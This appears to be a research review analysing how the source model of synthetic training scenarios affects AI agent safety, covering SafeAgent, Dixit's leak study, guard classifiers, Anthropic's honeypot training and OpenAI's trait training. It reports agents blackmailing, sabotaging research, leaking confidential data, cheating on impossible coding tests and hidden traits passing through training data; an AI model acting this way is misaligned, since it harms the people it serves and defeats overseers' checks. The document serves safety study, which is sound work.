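The experiments with simulated users measured helpfulness. For safety, the closest published comparison of writers is a small experiment in *SafeAgent*, where Zhou and colleagues trained agents on data from three models and tested them all on the same 50 scenarios. The agents became much safer whichever model supplied the data. But with only one test set, the experiment can't show whether an agent does better on scenarios by the model that wrote its training data, and the paper isn't entirely clear about who wrote the test scenarios.

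### How SafeAgent makes a scenario

The writer composes a request from a set of tools and a type of harm, as in the disk-space example. An agent then works on the request while a judge checks each action. When the agent attempts something unsafe, the pipeline stops and saves the request and the steps so far as the finished scenario.

The agent then retries the step it got wrong. If the judge still finds its action unsafe, another model criticises the action and the agent tries again, up to ten times. The agent under training learns to produce the resulting safe action. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to delete three notes titled "financialReport", and a search finds four with exactly that title. GPT-4 decides to delete the first three it sees, while the trained agent stops to confirm which notes the user means.

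Test scenarios have the same form. The agent reads a request and the steps so far, then takes the next step. The judge decides whether that step is safe.

### Three training writers and one test set

Zhou and colleagues used training data from GPT-4o in their main experiments. To see whether the method depended on GPT-4o, they replaced it with Claude 3.5 or Qwen-72B-Instruct and retrained two small agents. They tested the agents on SEDA, a set of 50 scenarios from their own pipeline.

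| Agent | Untrained | Trained on GPT-4o's data | Trained on Claude 3.5's data | Trained on Qwen-72B's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 12 | 62 | 60 | 76 |
| Qwen-7B | 20 | 68 | 70 | 70 |

Every trained agent gained at least 48 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the pipeline's design rather than any one model's ability, and the size and consistency of the gains support this conclusion.

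The paper doesn't specify which of GPT-4o's tasks the other models took over. GPT-4o normally wrote the requests, simulated the tools and judged the actions. If Claude only wrote the requests, GPT-4o still made up the files and emails in the "Claude" scenarios, and the writers differed less than the table suggests.

The three writers presumably also worked from the same prompt, which includes three complete sample requests. These shared examples could make the models' scenarios more alike than their usual writing. One sample request involves a file of tweets in the home folder of a user called "johndoe", and a "johndoe" also owns a process in a simulated listing elsewhere in the paper, though the name is a common placeholder and this may be a coincidence.

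### Who wrote the test?

In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4o as the writer, simulator and judge in an appendix table of settings. However, where they introduce the test sets, they write that Qwen-turbo "serves as the base model for fair comparison", without explaining what it was the base model for. They add that this differs from "other baselines", and then name GPT-4o as the model that wrote and simulated the training data. The contrast suggests that Qwen-turbo helped to write the tests, but doesn't confirm it.

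If GPT-4o wrote SEDA, the agents trained on GPT-4o's data took a test written by the same model as their training data, while the other agents took a test written by an unfamiliar model. The agents trained on GPT-4o's data had no visible advantage. Llama-8B scored 62 after training on GPT-4o's data and an average of 68 after training on the other two models' data. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 68 and 70.

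If Qwen-turbo wrote SEDA, no agent had trained on scenarios from the model that wrote the test, and the closest relative among the training writers is Qwen-72B. Sun and colleagues' classifier had trouble telling Qwen models of different sizes apart, so Qwen-turbo's scenarios might resemble the ones Qwen-72B wrote for training. Llama-8B's results fit this idea, since it scored 76 after training on Qwen-72B's data and an average of 61 after training on the other writers' data. Qwen-7B scored about the same in both cases (70 and 69), which doesn't fit, but it is less suitable for this comparison because it belongs to the same family as the writer and self-bias could affect its score.

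The results for Claude are the most useful because they can be interpreted without knowing whether GPT-4o or Qwen-turbo wrote the test. In either case, the agents trained on Claude's data were tested on requests written by another company's model, and they still gained 48 and 50 points. An agent can therefore learn a good deal about safety that isn't tied to the style of the model that wrote its training data. Nobody knows how much higher these agents would have scored on scenarios written by Claude.

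### Why one column can't give the gap

A full comparison of scenario writers would have GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen-72B each write a test set as well as a training set, giving nine scores per agent. *SafeAgent* reports at most three of these.

Assume again that GPT-4o wrote SEDA. Under the additive model, the difference between two agents in that column is

S[GPT-4o, GPT-4o] − S[Claude, GPT-4o] = (t_GPT-4o − t_Claude) + b

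Both agents took the same test, so its difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted, but differences in the quality of their training data don't. For Llama-8B the difference is 62 − 60 = 2 points. This could equally mean that GPT-4o's data were 2 points better and there was no same-writer bonus, or that they were 8 points worse and the bonus was 10 points.

A test set written by Claude would distinguish the two cases. Suppose the agent trained on GPT-4o's data scored 50 on it and the agent trained on Claude's data scored 68 (both numbers are invented). The same-writer gap would be ((62 − 50) − (60 − 68)) / 2 = 10 points. If the agents scored 60 and 58 instead, the gap would be zero.

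### How much of the difference could be chance?

Llama-8B's score of 76 after training on Qwen-72B's data stands out from the 62 it reached with GPT-4o's. On 50 scenarios, this means 38 safe actions against 31. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. The observed 14 points is only one and a half times that, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 32 points. The comparison also stands out partly because it is one of the largest in the table, and the largest of several noisy differences usually overstates the real one.

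The scores aren't independent, because both agents took the same test. If their results differed on only seven scenarios, all in favour of Qwen-72B's data, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016). If they differed on 17, with 12 in favour of Qwen-72B's data and five against, chance would be a plausible explanation (p = 0.14). The paper doesn't give results for individual scenarios, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

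Running the agents repeatedly on the same 50 scenarios wouldn't make the comparison much more precise. Llama-8B, trained on GPT-4o's data, acted safely in 62% of scenarios on a single attempt and in 56% on all five attempts, so it tends to pass or fail a given scenario every time. A more precise comparison needs more scenarios. It also needs repeated training, because a fresh batch of data from the same writer might produce a somewhat different agent, and the paper gives only one score per writer.

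### Test scenarios from other sources

In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained four agents on GPT-4o's data and tested them on SEDA and two other sets. One set has 50 scenarios based on ToolEmu's tasks, with new histories from the SafeAgent pipeline. Three human annotators produced the other set. They collected 50 terminal commands, experimented on real systems, and identified 32 practical cases with a safety risk. The table gives averages over the four agents.

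| Test set | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | 18.7 | 67.5 | 48.8 |
| ToolEmu scenarios | 27.0 | 68.5 | 41.5 |
| 32 real-world cases | 36.0 | 64.9 | 28.9 |

The gain from training is 20 points smaller on the human-written scenarios than on the pipeline's own, because the untrained agents scored higher on the human-written ones. The trained agents reached nearly the same score on all three sets, so the smaller gain is not evidence that part of the training worked only on familiar text.

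The agents started so low on SEDA because the pipeline saves a scenario only when an agent has just done something unsafe in it. Other untrained agents will tend to fail the same scenarios, which leaves more room for improvement. The annotators don't appear to have selected their cases this way.

Untrained agents' scores also don't reliably show how hard a test is. The real-world cases were the easiest set for the four untrained open models, but they were nearly as hard as SEDA for four closed models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5), which averaged 21 on SEDA, 33 on ToolEmu and 23 on the real-world cases. These scores don't fit the additive model, which gives each test set one level of difficulty for all agents.

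Equal final scores don't prove perfect transfer either. If the human cases were easier for the open models, the trained agents should have done better on them than on SEDA, but they did slightly worse. Training removed 60% of the unsafe actions on SEDA, 57% on ToolEmu and 45% on the human cases, so by this measure some of the benefit may not have transferred. The sets also differ in content. About 28% of SEDA's requests are malicious and none of ToolEmu's are, while the human cases are all based on terminal commands. There are only 32 human cases, so a single agent's score on them has a standard error of about 8 points.

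Training might also have taught a general habit of stopping, which would produce similar scores on any test made up of risky scenarios. Several of the paper's sample safe actions end the task. But people who checked the agents' full runs found that the trained agents met users' requests more often. On SEDA, Llama-8B's rate rose from 30% to 74%. All the test scenarios were risky, however, so the study can't show whether the agents refuse harmless tasks, or whether they refuse more of them when the text resembles their training data.

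GPT-4o judged both which actions were safe enough to train on and the final results, so the agents could have learned its preferences. Its agreement with human raters on safety was 0.51, compared with 0.63 among the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5-chat replaced GPT-4o as judge, the scores of two trained agents changed by at most 2 points. A program that searched for five kinds of dangerous command gave the same agents higher scores, 79% and 91%. The paper describes these two checks as covering only terminal scenarios, but the GPT-4o scores beside them are identical to those for all of ToolEmu. It gives no scores for untrained agents in either check, so the checks don't confirm the size of the gains.

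Zhou and colleagues also trained agents without two of the ten types of risk and tested them on those two. These agents did 28% better than untrained agents (presumably percentage points) and only 2.3% to 3.6% worse than agents trained on every type. This is evidence that caution carries over to new types of risk, but the writer of the training data stayed the same throughout. By these figures, full training gained only about 31 points, well below the 41.5 and 48.8 in the main results, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

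### Traits that pass from the writer to the agent

In *SafeAgent*, the scenario writer produces the request and an agent produces the action. When one model produces both the request and the action, the agent being trained may also learn to behave like that model.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic agent runs. Each run contains an instruction followed by tool calls and their results, with no reasoning in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one set of harmless runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote another from the same tasks and instructions. Dixit then ran each trained agent 1,000 times on a test from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite that gives the agent a chance to leak confidential information.

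| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Runs by Gemini that include harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same runs with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Dixit calls the difference between Gemini and Claude slight because the confidence intervals around the two rates almost overlap. The evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger than that suggests, since the 4.5-point gap between the writers is about three times its standard error of about 1.5 points. Claude was also the judge and might have favoured its own data, but Dixit found a similar difference with Gemini as the judge.

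The experiment's weakness is its single prompt. *SafeAgent* tested many scenarios a few times each, while Dixit tested one scenario many times, so Dixit's rates are precise for that scenario but may not hold for others. In the suite's blackmail scenario, both agents' rates were close to zero. Tests of covert scheming, adapted from scenarios by Apollo Research, found none in any agent.

The result is good evidence that the writer of the training data can affect an agent's safety even when the tasks are the same. It isn't a same-writer gap, because both agents took the same fixed test. An agent that leaks more in every writer's scenarios scores lower across its whole row of the writer table, and the gap formula correctly excludes that overall difference.

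It is also unclear whether the agents learned from the scenarios or from the actions, because Gemini and Claude generated every tool call that the agents learned to imitate. An agent could have copied which tools Gemini used, or their order, without learning anything from how Gemini described the situation.

Such traits can be hard to find, as Dixit's attempt to clean the data shows. Gemini wrote runs in which the agent sometimes did harm, for example by shutting down another agent's process, and then removed the harmful steps. Agents trained on the cleaned runs leaked as often as agents trained on the originals. Dixit argues that the instruction to write misbehaviour affects the whole run, not only the harmful steps. The trait could be in the names of tools and arguments or in the order of the calls, but Dixit didn't test which.

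The explanation may simply be that removing steps leaves gaps, which could make the cleaned runs differ from Gemini's ordinary harmless runs in ways unrelated to harmful intent. In the one example Dixit illustrates, the run shrinks from eight tool calls to five. But Dixit also cites earlier experiments that point towards hidden traits. In one, a model passed a trait to another model with the same base through unrelated data such as number sequences. In another, traits passed between model families and persisted after the entire dataset was paraphrased, so having a second model reword the scenarios may not remove them.

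General safety benchmarks wouldn't have revealed any of this, because all the training sets lowered scores on them by similar amounts, including the sets that led to very different rates of leaking.

### Who writes the data in other projects

Most projects that train on synthetic scenarios don't compare scenario writers, but their choice of test data determines what we can infer from their scores about new writers. Many of these projects train guards, which are classifiers that label an agent's work as safe or unsafe. Their results belong more with the evidence on text classifiers than with the evidence on agents.

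*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a guard whose training and evaluation data come from the same pipeline. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, trained a guard called Safiron on synthetic runs and tested it on scenarios that people had verified. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tested only on outside benchmarks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, reports results on data from its own pipeline and on outside data.

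| Project | Trains | Source of training scenarios | Source of test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Agent | GPT-4o, or Claude 3.5 or Qwen-72B in one experiment | SEDA (GPT-4o or Qwen-turbo, unclear), adapted ToolEmu tasks, 32 cases from people |
| Dixit | Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Published test suites |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Agent | Risky: its own pipeline (model not named in the description). Harmless: three public datasets | Outside benchmarks |
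| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Guard | Its own pipeline (model not named in the description) | ATBench, from a closely related pipeline, and R-Judge, from outside |
| *AgentDoG* | Guard | Its own pipeline | Includes data from the same pipeline |
| Huang and colleagues | Guard | AuraGen, which adds labelled risks to harmless synthetic runs | Pre-Exec Bench, verified by people |
| Xiong and colleagues | Guard | A team of simulated agents (model not clearly named) | Four outside benchmarks |
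| *SingGuard-NSFA* | Guard | 74 open models | The same pipeline with new prompts, and five outside datasets |

None of these projects reports a full writer table. Outside benchmarks can't replace one, because they usually differ in their tools, risks and labelling rules as well as their writer.

### An agent trained on one pipeline and tested elsewhere

The training data for the agent in *AgentDoG 1.5* nearly meet the conditions for a style shortcut. All 28,705 risky runs came from the project's own pipeline, while 50,000 harmless runs came from three public datasets, so the agent could have learned to be careful whenever text resembled the pipeline's. The cue is imperfect because the pipeline adds a danger to an otherwise harmless task, and the agent should still finish the harmless part where it can. The pipeline's style therefore appears in runs that call for ordinary work as well as in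 those that call for refusals.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on harmless runs only and another on harmless and risky runs. They tested both copies on benchmarks from other projects.

| Outside test | Untrained | Harmless runs only | Harmless and risky runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | 28.4% | 27.8% | 75.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentSecurityBench) | 90.4% | 85.2% | 23.8% |
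| Safe runs (Agent-SafetyBench) | 34.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 77.2% | 36.1% | 42.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed (AgentDyn) | 49.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% |

The first two rows are evidence against a pure style shortcut. An agent that was careful only with text from its own pipeline wouldn't have refused so many more of AgentHarm's requests or resisted so many more attacks.

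On Agent-SafetyBench, the safe rate rose by 19 points over the untrained model, but harmless runs alone account for 15 of those points. The risky scenarios added only about 4 points, so a comparison with the untrained model would greatly overstate their effect.

The last row could indicate too much caution. Adding the risky runs cut the completion of harmless AgentDyn tasks from 25.0% to 6.1%. But completion rose slightly on AgentDojo, so the drop isn't general. Most of the decline on AgentDojo, and much of the decline on AgentDyn, had already occurred with the harmless runs. The researchers don't report how the agent did on new scenarios from its own pipeline, and without that score we can't tell how much of its caution failed to carry over.

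### Guards tested on familiar and unfamiliar sources

*AgentDoG 1.5* allows a rough comparison of this kind because it evaluates its guards on one test from a related pipeline and one from outside. The table gives their accuracy before and after training.

| Underlying model | ATBench (related pipeline) | R-Judge (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.6 → 60.3 | 33.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.1 → 69.0 | 54.1 → 71.5 |
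| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9 → 72.4 | 81.0 → 92.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3 → 70.9 | 53.7 → 75.5 |

If the guards had mainly learned patterns specific to the pipeline, they should have improved more on ATBench than on R-Judge. Two of the four did, but the average gain was 18 points on ATBench and 23 on R-Judge. Three of the untrained models scored below chance on at least one test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format.

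A fifth guard, which also learned to identify the type of risk, did compare better with the leading closed models on the related test. It scored 78.4% on ATBench, higher than any of the closed models in the comparison, but 90.4% on R-Judge, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97.3%. This could be because the guard was familiar with the pipeline's writing, or because it had learned ATBench's definition of unsafe behaviour from labels based on the same list of risks.

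A guard reads the agent's actions along with the request and the tool outputs, so the model that plays the agent also writes part of the guard's input. Xiong and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model as the agent in their training data and Qwen3-32B as the agent in their tests. Their guard reduced the average rate of successful attacks on four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. The test scenarios came from outside sources, but the agent's style may still have resembled the training data because both agents were Qwen models. A fully held-out test would need an agent from another model family.

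*SingGuard-NSFA* comes closest to removing the shortcut from the training data. Each of its 74 writers produces risky and harmless items in pairs that share surface features, so a writer's style is little help in predicting whether an item is risky. Its four guards reached F1 scores of at least 94% on new data from the same pipeline, and the largest scored 91.3% on items from the five outside datasets. This small drop may understate the difficulty of the outside data, because about 67% of the outside items are risky, compared with just under half of the pipeline's own, and a higher share of risky items tends to raise F1.

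The pipeline's training and test items appear to come from the same 74 models, so the higher scores don't come from a held-out-writer split. The team could create such a split from its existing data by training on items from 64 of the writers and testing on items from the other ten. It would also have to track which examples each writer saw, because in the second round every model received other models' items to imitate. Otherwise, some of the ten writers' habits could reach the training set through models that imitated them.

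## Experiments that keep the writer fixed and change the situation

An agent may do worse on new scenarios simply because the situations are unfamiliar. In that case, it might do just as badly if the model that wrote its training scenarios had also written the new ones. This rival explanation overlaps with the route through familiar dangers, but it covers any change in the situation, such as a new task, a new role for the agent or different tools.

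Experiments that keep the source of the training data fixed can show how much behaviour varies for reasons other than the writer. Three projects from 2026 provide such evidence, but none compares training writers, so none gives a same-writer gap.

### Two training sets by Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, scenarios that tempt an agent to do something wrong. In these tests, it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

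The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. In one, an agent that assesses damage to boats reads staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival AI system. They collected the model's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned it on those. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every training example showed an agent behaving well in a situation much like the tests.

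Training on improved responses to the same kind of scenario worked much better. When collecting the responses, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. It led the model to reason more about ethics in its responses instead of just ignoring the temptation.

In a second dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. These users have reasonable goals but could reach them by breaking norms or weakening oversight. For example, one user who runs cybersecurity for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model only gives advice and uses no tools, so these conversations look much less like the tests than the honeypots do.

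| Training data, all written by Claude | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Honeypots with safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that training on scenarios very similar to the tests did not improve results on a broader automated assessment that the researchers had held out from training. The model trained on advice did better on this assessment than the models trained on honeypots.

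Claude wrote both the honeypots and the advice conversations, but transfer varied widely between them, so the writer's identity can't explain all of it. If familiarity with Claude's writing were the full explanation, the honeypots should have helped at least as much as the advice, because they exposed the model to up to 28 times as much of Claude's text. This reasoning holds whoever wrote the broader assessment. The honeypot training failed to help on a test by the same writer if Claude wrote it, and the benefit of the advice carried over to a new writer if someone else did.

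In the additive model, two training sets by the same writer get the same bonus, b, on any given test. Comparing them cancels b and leaves only the difference in how well they teach. The experiment therefore can't measure the size of b, which could still account for part of each set's score.

Training on the advice did as well on the honeypot tests as training on the honeypots, with far less text. The simplest version of the rival explanation, that safety training works best in situations that resemble it, doesn't fit these results either, because it predicts that training on the honeypots would do better.

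Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern, though they also differ from one another in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that later Claude models also sometimes acted without permission in new simulated situations, although the study deliberately searched for failures.

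### The answers mattered more than the requests

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of removing some steps from the pipeline that produced the advice dataset. In the full pipeline, Claude drafted a user's request and then revised it to remove habits the researchers had noticed, such as having users introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would. Claude also wrote a response, and a fresh copy of Claude revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

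When the requests were not revised, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. When the responses were not revised, it was 19%. Removing some of Claude's more obvious habits from the requests therefore mattered much less on this test than the quality of the responses. If a developer compares two scenario writers and each also supplies the model answers, the developer could easily mistake a difference in answer quality for an effect of who wrote the scenarios.

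In variants of a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that another name makes the model fall back on what it learned about AI characters before safety training. Two writers could therefore get different safety scores only because they named the agent differently.

Another experiment started with training chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers kept the users' messages the same but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The model never needed the tools. When the researchers mixed these versions with the original chats, misconduct on the honeypot tests fell slightly but significantly faster during training. The style of the users' messages can't explain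 the improvement, since those messages hadn't changed, but the new system prompts could have introduced some new style.

The comparison between honeypots and advice is less controlled because the two datasets differ in who faces the dilemma, whether the model has to act, how the pipeline produced the responses, and how much text there is. They also came from different prompts, and Suh and colleagues showed with simulated users that one model with two prompts can behave like two writers. The writer was the "same" only in that Claude models wrote both datasets.

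Kutasov and colleagues didn't have another company's model write a second version of either dataset. Claude wrote both the scenarios and the responses, and the model being trained was also a Claude model. Claude's scenarios might have been less natural for an agent from another model family, or that agent might have learned less from Claude's reasoning.

### Why safety might transfer less well than skill

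Agents often learn to complete new tasks more readily than to complete them safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap is partly due to the nature of safety. Two similar tasks may call for similar actions when safety doesn't matter, but for quite different actions when it does. An agent would then find it harder to work out the safe action for a new task from the tasks it has seen.

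They prove a version of this claim for a simple control problem. A system has a state x, such as a machine's position and speed, and a controller chooses an action u at each step:

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t] + D w[t]

Here w is a disturbance, and the matrices A, B and D set how strongly the old state, the action and the disturbance affect the new state. The controller loses reward at each step according to

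x[t]ᵀ Q x[t] + u[t]ᵀ R u[t]

The matrix Q defines the task by determining which states are penalised. R sets the penalty for acting and stays fixed. The best controller multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the task. This matrix is K_unsafe(Q) if the controller maximises its average reward, and K_safe(Q) if it maximises its reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

The theorem compares how sharply the two controllers change between tasks. The measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest value of

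‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

over all pairs of tasks. A high value means that a small change in the task can require a large change in the controller. Under certain conditions on the matrices, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

where α, at most 1, measures how closely A, B and R reach their extreme values in the same direction. In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, which makes the factor 0.243 / ‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller must be at least 4.9 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, the factor is 0.81, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In the simulations, it was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem gave no such guarantee.

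The theorem covers only this kind of system and one kind of safety, coping with disturbances. It addresses generalisation only indirectly, through sensitivity, which earlier work links to the difficulty of generalising. Slutzky and colleagues therefore ran experiments on other systems, including a language model agent.

### Thirty customer-records tasks

The language model experiment used 30 tasks in customer-records software, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number. The researchers trained on 24 tasks and tested on the other six. GPT-5.2 acted as both a safe and an unsafe teacher. The safe teacher had rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits, while the unsafe teacher had no such rules.

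A small agent, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to imitate one of the two teachers without seeing the rules. The error is the percentage of steps where its action differed from its teacher's.

| Teacher | Error on the 24 training tasks (new examples) | Error on the six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

Moving to new tasks raised the error by about 9 points with the safe teacher and 1 point with the unsafe one. The teacher and the source of the tasks stayed the same, so a change of writer can't explain these increases. If a new scenario writer also introduces new tasks, a developer could see a similar increase and wrongly attribute it to the writer's style.

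However, a higher error doesn't necessarily mean a less safe agent, because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. A suitable warning in slightly different words counted as a mistake. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions across all the examples and the unsafe teacher took 2,349. The extra actions, about 12% of the safe teacher's total, were presumably mostly warnings. If the agent left out or reworded about three quarters of them on new tasks, that alone would produce the 9-point difference in error between the two teachers. The published error rates don't show how often the agent gave no warning at all, which is what matters for safety.

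The size of the effect may also depend on using a small agent and a narrow training set. Zhou and colleagues trained their agents on a wider range of scenarios, and those agents performed only slightly worse on types of risk left out of training.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough to make agents safe on new ones. They taught their agent what to do without explaining why. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that explanations might help an agent apply a rule to a new task, but neither group tested this on the other's tasks.

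### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

Training on model-written conversations can also improve a model's results on many tests from other sources. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained an OpenAI model to show traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks than a model trained with the same amount of compute but without this data.

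A language model, which the paper doesn't name, wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received a description of one of 15 traits and one of 12 subject areas, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the trained model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the rest.

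The tests included published benchmarks from other organisations, internal OpenAI tests, and health tests with scoring criteria written by physicians. One set of tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, came from Anthropic and was written by a model. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The researchers also tested the model on new conversations from their own pipeline, covering seven of the traits.

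| Test | Average gain over the comparison model, in points |
|---|---|
| New conversations from the training pipeline | 20.1 |
| All 53 independent tests | 9.1 |
| The 16 that used data from real use | 3.6 |
| The other 37 | about 11.5 |

The last figure follows from the two above it. Of the 53 changes, 30 were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines.

The gain was largest on the pipeline's own conversations and smallest on data from real use, which is the pattern we would expect from a same-writer effect. But the pipeline's test also measures the traits that the training rewarded, with the same kind of criteria, and this could produce the same pattern. The comparison model may also have had less room to improve in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one training writer.

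Part of the gain could come from refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on 20 tests, using only the cases where neither refused, and found an average gain of 11 points. The published scores give an average gain of about 20 points on the seven tests that came from the training pipeline and 6 on the other 13. Refusals therefore don't explain why the gain was larger on the pipeline's own tests.

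The researchers also changed the subject matter while keeping the same kind of training. One model trained only on health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. It avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, versus 13.6% for the comparison model. Another model, trained on everything except health and science, still improved on health tests. These tests covered new subjects and, in many cases, used text from new sources, so neither change prevents safety training from transferring.

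The training used conversations, so the evidence about agents comes only from the tests. In a test of deceptive tool use, misbehaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. The model also refused more often in that test, which may account for some of the drop.

A final experiment kept the same conversations and changed only what the training rewarded. The model improved significantly on seven of ten outside tests when the researchers rewarded the beneficial traits, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness instead. Exposure to the writer's text was therefore not enough to produce the outside gains. The comparison leaves out the pipeline's own test, where any benefit from familiarity with the writer would be most likely to appear.

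## How to measure the same-writer gap

A developer can measure the same-writer gap for safety by training one agent on each writer's scenarios and testing every agent on every writer's scenarios. No published study appears to have done this, although Suh and colleagues made a similar comparison for simulated users. The main difficulty is keeping everything except the writer the same.

### The experiment step by step

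1. Choose at least three models from different developers as writers, and recruit a group of human authors.
2. Draw up specifications that give the risk category, the tools, a rough length, and whether the scenario is risky or harmless. Every writer gets the same ones.
3. Have each writer produce a training set and a test set from separate specifications. The sets should be the same size for every writer.
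4. Have one outside model supply the safe responses for all the training sets.
5. Train a copy of the same agent on each writer's training set, and repeat the training several times.
6. Test every agent on every writer's test set, with one simulator and one judge.
7. Fill in two tables, one for safety scores on risky scenarios and one for refusals of harmless tasks.

The gap is then the average of the cells where the writers match minus the average of the rest.

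For the disk-space example, the specification might list data loss, a terminal, a request of under 100 words, and a danger that appears only in a tool's output. The harmless version would keep the subject and the tools but make every file safe to delete. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 records of agents at work, also pairs safe and unsafe versions of one scenario, but some of its safe versions keep the danger and show the agent handling it. A harmless task in this experiment must contain no danger, so that any refusal is a mistake.

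Writers should produce the files and emails in advance, as Ruan and colleagues' writers did with the files. If the simulator made them up, every scenario would contain a lot of text in the simulator's style, and the measured gap would probably be too small. Using the same sample scenarios in every prompt could also make the writers more alike. Cegin and colleagues found that human examples make model-written text more useful, so a reasonable compromise is to draw different examples at random from a human-written pool for each scenario.

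Human authors are the main expense. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each scenario costs $6 to $7.50. At that rate, a training set of 2,000 would cost $12,000 to $15,000, and a test set of 360 would cost about $2,200 to $2,700. A team that can afford only the test set can still measure how each agent performs on human-written scenarios, but can't calculate a gap for the human authors.

### What each control is for

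Models from the same family should count as one writer, and so should models trained on each other's outputs, because their styles may be too similar for a fair test. The developer should also hold out each family in turn, because the result from a single family could be misleading. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* reports that when a BERT detector of machine-written text was tested on each of seven model families after training on the others, its accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 96.7%.

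The agent's underlying model should be unrelated to all the writers, so that self-bias doesn't affect the results in the table. Xu and colleagues found much less self-bias when models wrote in English than when they wrote in languages they knew less well. The risk may therefore be small for English scenarios, but it is easy to avoid.

The simulator and the judge should be unrelated to the writers too. Even then, the judge might favour agents whose training text matches the test. Ruan and colleagues checked whether their judge, Qwen3-32B, was lenient towards its own runs by counting how many of the runs that GPT-5 had labelled as scheming it also caught. It caught 87.8% when Qwen3-32B was the agent, and 83.7% and 90.2% for two other agents, so it showed no sign of leniency. A developer could make the same comparison between matching and non-matching cells to see whether the judge contributes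 to the gap.

Safe responses have to come from one source because changing the answers can alter an agent's safety even when the questions stay the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on general questions. The model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests after training on answers it had written itself than after training on the datasets' original answers.

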